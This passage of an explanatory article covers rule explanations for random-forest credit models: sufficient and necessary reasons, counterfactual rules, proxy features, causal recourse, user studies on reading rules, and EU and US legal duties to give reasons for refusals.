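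$$\forall x:\ \Big[K(x)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i=v_i\Big]\ \rightarrow\ f(x)=c.$$

Constraining the possible inputs can only remove counterexamples, so every sufficient set of features stays sufficient, and a smaller set may now be enough. Suppose the lender turns away anyone with a debt ratio (D) over 50 and an income (I) of at most 35 before using the forest. Consider an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 and an income of 33, for whom the forest predicts repayment. Without the constraint, the rule "D at most 50 and I over 30" guarantees this prediction. With it, "I over 30" is enough, because the lender has already turned away every exception.

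Some constraints, such as a loan having exactly one purpose, are certain and take almost no effort to include. The 2023 method of Izza and colleagues builds this one in by treating the yes-or-no columns of one category as a single feature. For single trees, they found in 2022 that adding constraints written as simple if-then rules does not make the problem fundamentally harder.

The main difficulty with most other constraints is that someone has to write them down or a program has to learn them from data. If a constraint is false for an applicant, the guarantee doesn't hold for that applicant, and the applicants affected are the unusual ones. Learning constraints from a small data set is especially risky. If a certain kind of borrower makes up 1% of all applicants, a sample of 200 past loans has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. A program could then learn a constraint that rules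 out such borrowers, and give one of them a "guaranteed" reason that is false.

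## What an accurate rule does not show

A rule's guarantee covers only the inside of its box. The forest predicts default for every possible borrower with D over 40 and I at most 30. But an applicant who receives this rule will probably use it to answer other questions, such as how to get a loan next time or why borrowers default, and it can be badly misleading on those even though it has no exceptions.

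### Leaving the box

Applicant A has a D of 55 and an I of 25, so the rule applies. Suppose A's income rises to 33. The rule no longer applies, but the forest still predicts default, because A now has the same figures as applicant B. The rule is a sufficient condition, since meeting it is enough for a prediction of default. But "I at most 30" is not a necessary condition, because the forest can predict default without it.

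The forest predicts default only if D is over 40, I is at most 35, and either D is over 50 or I is at most 30. Breaking any one of these conditions changes the prediction. A can lower the debt ratio to 40, earn more than 35, or make smaller changes to both, for instance to a D of 50 and an I of 31. A search for the fewest changed features would miss this last option, although it may be the easiest for A.

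Violating a necessary condition does not always change a model's answer. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) illustrates this with a patient called Susan, who is over 55, is overweight and has blood type A. A decision tree classifies her as susceptible to a disease, and one necessary condition is that she is overweight or has blood type A. Violating it means changing both her weight class and her blood type. Of the six ways to do this, only three change the tree's answer. Ji and Darwiche therefore compute a stricter kind of condition, for which every violation changes the answer. To do this for a forest, they first translate it into a large logical circuit. For forests of up to 100 trees, each at most four tests deep, this took between half a second and 53 minutes per class, depending on the data set.

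*Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) defines a counterfactual rule as a range of values for a few features that changes the prediction with high probability while the other features stay the same. The method first looks for the smallest set of features that could change the prediction. It tests a set by holding the other features at the applicant's values and estimating how often similar records get the desired prediction. It then collects the leaves in which the desired prediction is likely and merges neighbouring ones into the largest possible box.

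The forest predicts repayment for 30 of the 50 past loans with an income of at most 30, but for only 10 of the 30 with a debt ratio over 50. If the method required a probability of at least 50%, it would choose the debt ratio for A and return "D at most 40, with income unchanged". This rule would leave out that earning over 35 also works. The method favours changes that are common in the data and makes no assumption about which changes the applicant could make.

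Amoukou and Brunel tried the method on 1,566 California districts with house values below $100,000, setting a target of $200,000 to $250,000. It found a change that reached the target for every district. In one district with 703 rooms and 212 households, the rule required 2,132 to 3,546 rooms and 214 to 491 bedrooms, with a probability of 97%. With the number of households unchanged, that is at least ten rooms per household. The rule may describe the model correctly, but nobody could make that change.

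### Several valid reasons for one case

A's prediction has two equally correct reasons, "D over 40 and I at most 30" and "D over 50 and I at most 35". Each one invites a different mistake:

| What A changes | First rule still applies | Second rule still applies | Forest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 33 | no | yes | default |
| Debt ratio falls to 50 | yes | no | default |
| Both of these | no | no | repayment |
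| Income rises to 36 | no | no | repayment |
| Debt ratio falls to 40 | no | no | repayment |

An applicant who sees only the first rule will try to earn a little more, and one who sees only the second will try to owe a little less. Neither step alone changes the prediction, because it can change only if every sufficient reason stops holding. Izza and colleagues use this relationship to compute explanations.

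A program or its developer chooses which reason the applicant sees. The choice can depend on a random draw of trees, as in LionForests, or on how the program measures the size of a box. It can also serve the interests of whoever gives the explanation. Susan's age and weight are enough for her classification, and so are her age and blood type. A doctor who mentions her weight tells her about something she can try to change, unlike her blood type.

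Most cases have only a few reasons, but some have hundreds. Ji and Darwiche counted the minimal sets of feature values that determine a prediction, also called abductive explanations, for up to 100 cases in each of 19 data sets. The average number per case ranged from 1 for iris flowers to 761 for a set of radar measurements. It was below seven on 13 of the data sets and about 29 or more on the other six, all of which had at least 13 features. Even a forest with only nine trees averaged 45 per case. The counts are also low in one respect, because this definition gives A a single reason, a D of 55 combined with an I of 25, which becomes two when a program widens the values into boxes.

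Even so, in every data set, changing fewer than two features was enough, on average, to overturn a prediction. In the radar data the average was 1.7 features, despite the 761 reasons. A change has to break every reason to overturn a prediction, so if changing one or two features is enough, each reason must include at least one of them. The reasons are therefore less varied than you would expect from their number, and a good summary would name the features they share. Susan's two reasons, for example, both include her age.

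Finding the shared features this way requires a full list of reasons, which took 77 seconds per case on the radar data. A faster remedy is to fix one selection rule in advance and apply it to everyone. For example, the rule could be to choose the largest box, which Izza and colleagues prefer because they think the broadest explanation is the most likely to make sense to a person. A fixed rule prevents the lender from picking a convenient reason for each applicant, but the applicant still doesn't learn the other reasons.

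### Thresholds that look exact

The lender's first tree splits at a debt ratio of 40, which was only slightly better than 30. If one of the 29 borrowers with a D between 30 and 40 who repaid had defaulted instead, the best first split would have been 30, with a weighted impurity of 0.313 compared with 0.318 for 40. The rule "D over 40" therefore doesn't show that 40 is a real limit in borrowers' finances.

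Even when the choice of split is clear, the training data don't determine its exact threshold. Tree programs commonly place the threshold halfway between the nearest records on either side. If the closest past loans had debt ratios of 38 and 42, the threshold would be 40, but any other value between them would divide the training data in the same way. The data would therefore give no reason to treat applicants with ratios of 39 and 41 differently.

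The lender can measure this uncertainty by drawing new samples from its past loans, growing a new forest on each and noting how far the thresholds move. That multiplies the computing time by the number of samples, and the rule becomes "D over roughly 30 to 40", which reflects the uncertainty but is useless for a case at 35. SIRUS allows splits only at fixed points, which makes thresholds recur from one sample to the next, but partly because it merges nearby values. A recurring threshold may still be some distance from the best one.

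Thresholds can also be meaningless as a group when the real boundary is slanted. Suppose that people default exactly when their monthly spending S exceeds their monthly earnings E, and that both are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100. A tree can only approximate this single condition with a staircase. If it divides S into k equal bands and splits E at the middle of each band, it needs 2k boxes. Its predictions are wrong in two small triangles in each band, and the triangles from all k bands together contain 1/(4k) of all cases.

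| Bands of S | Boxes | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |

With five bands, one rule is "S between 40 and 60 and E at most 50, predict default". It is right for 95% of the people in its box. But none of the numbers in the ten rules has any meaning, though a reader would naturally take earnings of 50 to be some kind of limit. The rule predicts default for someone with an S of 42 and an E of 48, even though they spend less than they earn. A forest averages many staircases with different steps, so its overall boundary can come close to the diagonal, but its individual leaf rules are as blocky as before.

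The simplest remedy is to add the difference S − E as a new feature, after which one split at 0 is enough. But someone has to think of the right combination first, and 20 features give 190 possible pairs. Another option is SLIM, which fits small equations in the leaves. It came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 numerical data sets in Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison. In the simulations, however, it took a median of 1.1 minutes, while most methods took under nine seconds. When the underlying effects were linear, a linear equation or a tree method with equations imitated the forest best, so it is worth fitting a linear model before extracting any rules.

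### Boxes without data

The rule "D over 50" also covers a borrower with a debt ratio of 500, whose yearly payments are five times their income. The lender has surely never made such a loan. A tree's prediction does not show this, because the tree's outermost boxes extend to infinity and every case inside a box gets the same prediction.

At a debt ratio of 500, the forest's prediction of default for low incomes is at least plausible, but the forest provably predicts repayment for everyone with an income over 35, whatever their debt ratio. For example, an applicant with a D of 500 and an I of 36 gets one default vote and two repayment votes. If the lender used "I over 35" as the reason for approving applicant C, the reason would be correct and its guarantee would hold, but the same rule would also approve someone who could not pay.

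Izza and colleagues avoid infinite boxes by giving each feature a fixed range. In one of their examples, a model predicts a high risk of disease for people aged 60 or over who weigh at least 80 kg. The explanation for a 65-year-old is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150", but the upper limits, 80 years and 150 kg, are just the ends of the declared ranges. A reader can't tell them from limits the model learned. The lender could mark the two kinds of limit differently and print the highest and lowest values among the past loans in the box. This would make each rule longer and still wouldn't reveal gaps in the middle of a box.

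Amoukou and Brunel build their counterfactual rules only from leaves that contain training records, which limits the rules to regions with data. They also check every suggested change with an isolation forest, which scores how unusual a record is. They compared their method with Counterfactual Explanation Trees, an earlier method that divides the input space with a decision tree and assigns one change to each part. On data about criminal reoffending, the earlier method changed 98% of the predictions for one of the two classes, but the isolation forest classified all of the resulting records as outliers. Their method changed 90% of those predictions, and 73% of the resulting records passed the isolation forest check.

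But the newer method gave longer advice, changing four features per person on average, compared with two for the earlier method. The comparison also favours the newer method somewhat, because that method already uses an isolation forest to pick its suggestions.

### Stand-ins

When two features are correlated, a forest can split on one although the other is responsible for the outcome. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) simulates an outcome that is the sum of two features plus random noise, alongside three other features that have no effect. The two features that affect the outcome have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while each of the other three has a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. The paper reports 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 records each, measuring importance by how much each feature's splits reduced impurity.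 On average, all three features with no effect ranked above the two that affect the outcome.

A useless feature can make a better first split than a real one because it carries information about both real features. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for a real feature. When the correlation between the two real features was also 0.8, their correlation with the outcome rose to 0.84, and they ranked first again. In a lender's data, an applicant's neighbourhood could be a useless feature of this kind if it reflects both income and job security. A rule about the neighbourhood would then have high lift, hold up on new records and recur in many trees, but moving house would not make anyone more likely to repay.

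Fröhlich and colleagues' remedy weights the records differently at each split, so that the feature being evaluated is no longer correlated with the rest. In two of the hardest settings, the score for how well the importance values separated real from useless features rose from 0.42 to 1.00 and from 0.51 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy on ordinary test data (the share of variance explained) differed by at most 0.018. The extra computing time grows with the number of features the weighting takes into account, which was up to ten here. The remedy also requires growing a new forest, so it can't repair the explanation of one already in use.

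Correlation between features can make the usual importance scores for an existing forest too low or too high. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that features which duplicate each other share their importance, so each looks weaker than it would alone. Another common score shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) points out that accuracy may hardly fall at all if the forest can get the same information from a correlated feature. It proposes finding the correlated features and removing them together, though this no longer shows which one matters. Shuffling can also inflate the score, because it creates records unlike any in the data. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for this inflation.

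Milder correlation does less damage. In one family of simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, where groups of features had a correlation of only 0.3, inTrees and node harvest found comparatively many of the real features and used none of the useless ones.

Raising the minimum support or precision doesn't remove rules based on stand-ins for a cause, since the association in the data is real. *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining* (2015) therefore tests each rule as a medical cohort study would, by comparing groups that differ in the rule's condition. Far fewer rules passed than ordinary rule mining produced, and they may be too few to classify every record. The test also can't adjust for features that nobody recorded, which might include job security.

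Other methods need stronger assumptions or data beyond one ordinary data set. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule learner that provably avoids spurious associations, but only for simple combinations of yes-or-no conditions and under assumptions about how the outcome arises. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020) uses data from a randomized experiment to keep its trees from relying on spurious associations. For the lender, that could mean granting some loans at random, including to people it expects to default.

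### Acting on a rule

An applicant who follows a rule may change the prediction without changing the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid. Someone who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms and gets a better prediction, but is just as infectious. Similarly, applicant A could move a loan into a partner's name. If that lowered A's debt ratio to 40, the forest would predict repayment, although the household would owe the same amount.

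König and colleagues used simulated data, in which they knew every cause, to test how often advice leads to real improvement. Random forests made the predictions in two of the four settings, and logistic regressions in the other two. In one test, the model predicted programmers' skill from causes of skill, such as a university degree, and from signs of it, such as the number of code changes on their GitHub profile. Two existing methods of generating advice, including one that accounted for how features affect each other, recommended only changes to the profile. The model then accepted the applicants, but almost none of them had become more skilled. The improvement rate was close to zero in all three settings where the signs were easy to change. Models retrained on the same data, with similar accuracy, often rejected people who had followed the advice.

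In the fourth setting, every feature was a real cause, so gaming was impossible. The advice that took account of causes still led to improvement in only about half the cases, because it was designed to bring people just past the model's 50% threshold, where a good outcome is only slightly more likely than a bad one.

Their own method recommends only changes to causes, such as getting a degree, and picks the cheapest one that improves the outcome with a chosen probability γ. If the model accepts people whose score exceeds t, and its scores after the change are accurate on average, the probability of acceptance is at least

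$$\frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}.$$

With γ at 95% and t at 50%, that gives 90%. Improvement and acceptance rates were both high in the experiments, and retraining hardly affected them. But the advice took more effort to follow, and the method needs at least a correct diagram of which features cause which, with no hidden common causes. The experiments assumed this knowledge, which lenders rarely have. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that without the exact equations that link the features, nobody can guarantee that such advice will work, although it can still work with high probability.

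Even advice that aims only to change the prediction can fail, because changing one feature can change another. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio (D) of 45 and an income (I) of 28, and the counterfactual rule "I over 30, with D unchanged" is true. The applicant takes a job in another town that pays 31 and borrows money for a car to get there, which raises the debt ratio to 51. The forest again predicts default. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) makes this objection to treating counterfactual explanations as recommendations.

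If many people act on the same rule, it can stop working. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of borrowers who open credit card accounts they don't need in order to raise their credit scores. The scores then predict repayment less well, the lender retrains its model, and the old advice no longer works. Avasarala and colleagues prove that, if people's responses are weak enough, repeated retraining leads to a model that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have followed its advice. Their theory covers linear models rather than forests and needs a causal diagram.

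Advice and grounds for complaint therefore call for different explanations, as König and colleagues point out. Someone who wants to improve their chances needs to know what causes the outcome, while someone contesting a decision needs to know what the model used, including any proxies. If a forest refuses an applicant because of their neighbourhood, the rule is useless as advice but may be what the applicant needs for an appeal.

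## How people read rule explanations

A correct rule doesn't help a reader who misapplies it. The lender's readers might be loan officers, who see a rule beside each prediction and decide whether to follow the prediction, or applicants who want to know why the lender refused them. Several experiments have tested how people handle if-then rules. In the main ones, the rules explained a neural network or an invented system rather than a forest, so the results show how people read rules in general.

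### Predicting the model's output

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights*, asked 340 people online to predict the output of a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. One group saw rules drawn as a decision tree two or three tests deep. Another saw weights, which show how much each feature adds to a score, and a third saw a random mixture of the two. The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some without, and saw the right answer after each one.

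With the tree on screen, people in the rules group gave the right answer for about 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines, compared with 50% for guessing. Without it, they were right on about 64% of each. People who had learned from weights did about equally well either way. On wines without the explanation, they did better than the rules group, 72% to 64%. On mushrooms with the explanation visible, the rules group did better, 79% to 66%, probably in part because the mushroom data has fewer straight-line relationships. Rules therefore helped people who could look at them but were hard to remember. A loan officer should have the rule on screen with each case, since people may not remember a summary they read once in training.

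Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one feature just enough to flip the network's answer. On wines, people with rules succeeded 27% of the time and people with weights 44%. On mushrooms, there was no clear difference. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold in the tree. The tree only approximated the network, so the network's boundary was often somewhere else. Exact thresholds from a forest would remove that error, but a reader could still overlook a second sufficient reason, as applicant A might. Ordinary readers may also do worse than these participants, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test.

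*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller experiment comparing rules with examples. The researchers asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and using a system that recommended a higher or lower insulin dose. The system followed six simple rules, such as recommending a lower dose before more than 17 minutes of exercise. One group saw the rule behind each recommendation, another saw two similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named which of three features decided it.

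The rules group was better than the others at naming the deciding feature, although people without an explanation already did so nearly 70% of the time. The rules group was not detectably better at predicting the advice, but with only 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. People in the rules group also rated their understanding higher than those without explanations did, but across all participants these ratings had almost no relation to how well people predicted the advice. Asking readers whether a rule is clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether they can use it.

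### Following wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ideally, an explanation would reduce both. Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations do this with 45 other people and a version of the insulin system that was right only two-thirds of the time. Participants learned in practice rounds that it made mistakes. They then saw its advice, with or without an explanation, and chose a dose themselves.

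People who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make detectably more correct decisions. There were only two doses to choose from, so each extra time someone followed the advice, they made one more correct decision if it was right and one fewer if it was wrong. If the total stayed about the same, the extra cases must have been split roughly equally between right and wrong advice. The evidence that people followed the advice more often is weaker for rules than for examples. The difference for rules only just passed the usual statistical threshold, and it did so after the researchers excluded one person in the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

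*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures the effect of explanations written in ordinary sentences, separately for correct and wrong advice. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes one in which rules and examples both improved the joint performance of people and AI, with no significant difference between them. But joint performance can rise simply because people follow a mostly correct model more often, even if they notice none of its mistakes.

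A rule shows a loan officer which features led to a prediction. To see that the prediction is wrong, the officer usually needs information the forest doesn't have, such as the fact that an applicant paid off a large loan last week.

### Length and layout

Longer explanations take longer to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), people answered questions using invented rule sets of varying complexity. Nearly every kind of added complexity slowed them down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts had a much larger effect than repeated variables. The lender can therefore mention the debt ratio in every rule without slowing readers much, but defining a "strained borrower" in one rule and using the term in the next would slow them more. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Lage and colleagues, extended this work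 and measured accuracy and satisfaction as well.

Rules seem harder to use when they must be read in order. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) tested 70 undergraduates, who applied rule models from five methods to new cases. They were least accurate with the only model that joined its rules by "else-if". The paper introduced one of the competing methods, and its explanation that order was the cause is only a guess. But a separate comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues, reported in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), also found that people read unordered rules more accurately and efficiently than ordered ones. This is another reason for the lender to prefer two separate default rules to the five-line list from inTrees.

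The evidence on trees, tables and text is less consistent. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets*, trees worked better than a hierarchical table in a study of investment decisions, but in another study structured text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that matched a case.

Making a rule as short as possible can also make it too general. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, one person objected to a short rule for recognizing a bird because "it could apply to so many other birds."

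### Why longer rules can seem more convincing

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested whether people find shorter rules more believable. In five experiments, 390 people made about 3,000 judgments. In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of rules, one usually longer than the other, and chose the more plausible one. In one pair, both rules concluded that a mushroom is edible, but the short rule used only its smell, while the long one used its gill size, its surface, its single ring and the colour of its spores.

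The table shows Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people preferred longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | τ | τ after test questions about "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects and shorter rules on none. This preference can be reasonable, because an added condition often raises precision. In the lender's data, 51% of borrowers with D over 40 defaulted, compared with 80% of those who also had I at most 30. However, the two rules in most of the experiment's pairs had nearly the same support and precision, so the extra conditions were not evidence that the longer rule was more reliable.

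Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe older work in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because the rules were too short. Longer rules therefore seem to be more readily accepted but harder to apply. When inTrees removes conditions that add little to a rule's accuracy, the shorter rules may be easier to use but less convincing. A lender could also add unnecessary conditions to a rule to make a refusal look well-founded.

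Some of the preference may come from misreading "and". In everyday speech, "she invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two. An applicant who read R1 this way would think it covered everyone with a high debt ratio and everyone with a low income, which is 95 past loans instead of 20, with a default rate of 40% instead of 80%. In a study of *RuleMatrix* (2018), a tool that displays rules as a grid, one of the nine participants had trouble seeing that all the conditions in a rule must hold.

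Fürnkranz and colleagues tested a remedy by adding quiz questions in which one of the two rules contained conditions that could not both be true, so anyone who understood "and" should have preferred the other rule. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and became somewhat weaker for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, although the rules already required the conditions to hold "simultaneously". People who failed could not continue, so the quiz may have worked mainly by removing those who misread "and" rather than by teaching them. A lender can't screen its applicants like that. It could write "both of these are true" above the conditions, but the experiment suggests that some people would still misread them.

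Readers also tend to ignore support. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed some people how many films each rule covered and how many of those it got right. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). People leaned towards the rule with higher precision (τ = 0.24), but support made no detectable difference (τ = −0.08). Such readers would probably prefer the three-loan leaf, where every loan defaulted, to R1, where 16 of 20 did.

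Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, list ignoring support among 20 errors that could affect how people read rules. They recommend writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because psychologists have found that people make fewer mistakes with counts. But the people in the film experiment saw counts as well as percentages and still ignored support. Removing rules with very little support before anyone sees them, or showing a smoothed precision, is probably safer.

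### Legal duties to give a reason

European and US law both require lenders to explain certain decisions. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it provided suggested that her credit was very good.

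The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula or describing every step does not meet this duty, and a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

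In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders who refuse credit to give their reasons in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the requirement that these reasons be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An earlier circular, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2022), said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

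The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the duty to give reasons did not depend on them. On April 22, 2026, the Bureau issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to disparate impact (neutral policies that harm a protected group), special credit programs and deadlines for small business lending, but not to adverse action notices, so the requirement to give specific reasons appears to stand.

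Courts would have to decide how these standards apply to rules from a forest, but some cases look fairly clear. The table lists things the lender could tell applicant B, who has a D of 55 and an I of 33.

| Explanation given to B | EU standard | US standard |
|---|---|---|
| All leaf rules of a large forest | fails: not concise | fails: does not identify the principal reasons |
| R1, from a summary of the forest | fails: B does not satisfy it | fails: B does not satisfy it |
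| A rule using a feature the forest ignores, such as renting | fails: not what the lender applied | fails: not a factor the forest considered |
| R3, "D over 50" | doubtful: omits income | doubtful: omits income |
| "D over 50 and I at most 35" | probably passes | probably passes |
| The same rule, plus what would have changed the result | most likely to pass | probably passes |

A guaranteed rule with 12 conditions, like those for the German credit data, might fail both tests because it buries the main reasons.

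The last row matters because people are poor at working out from a rule what they would need to change. The lender should therefore tell B directly that the forest would have predicted repayment if B's debt ratio had been 50 or less, or if B's income had been over 35, with everything else the same.
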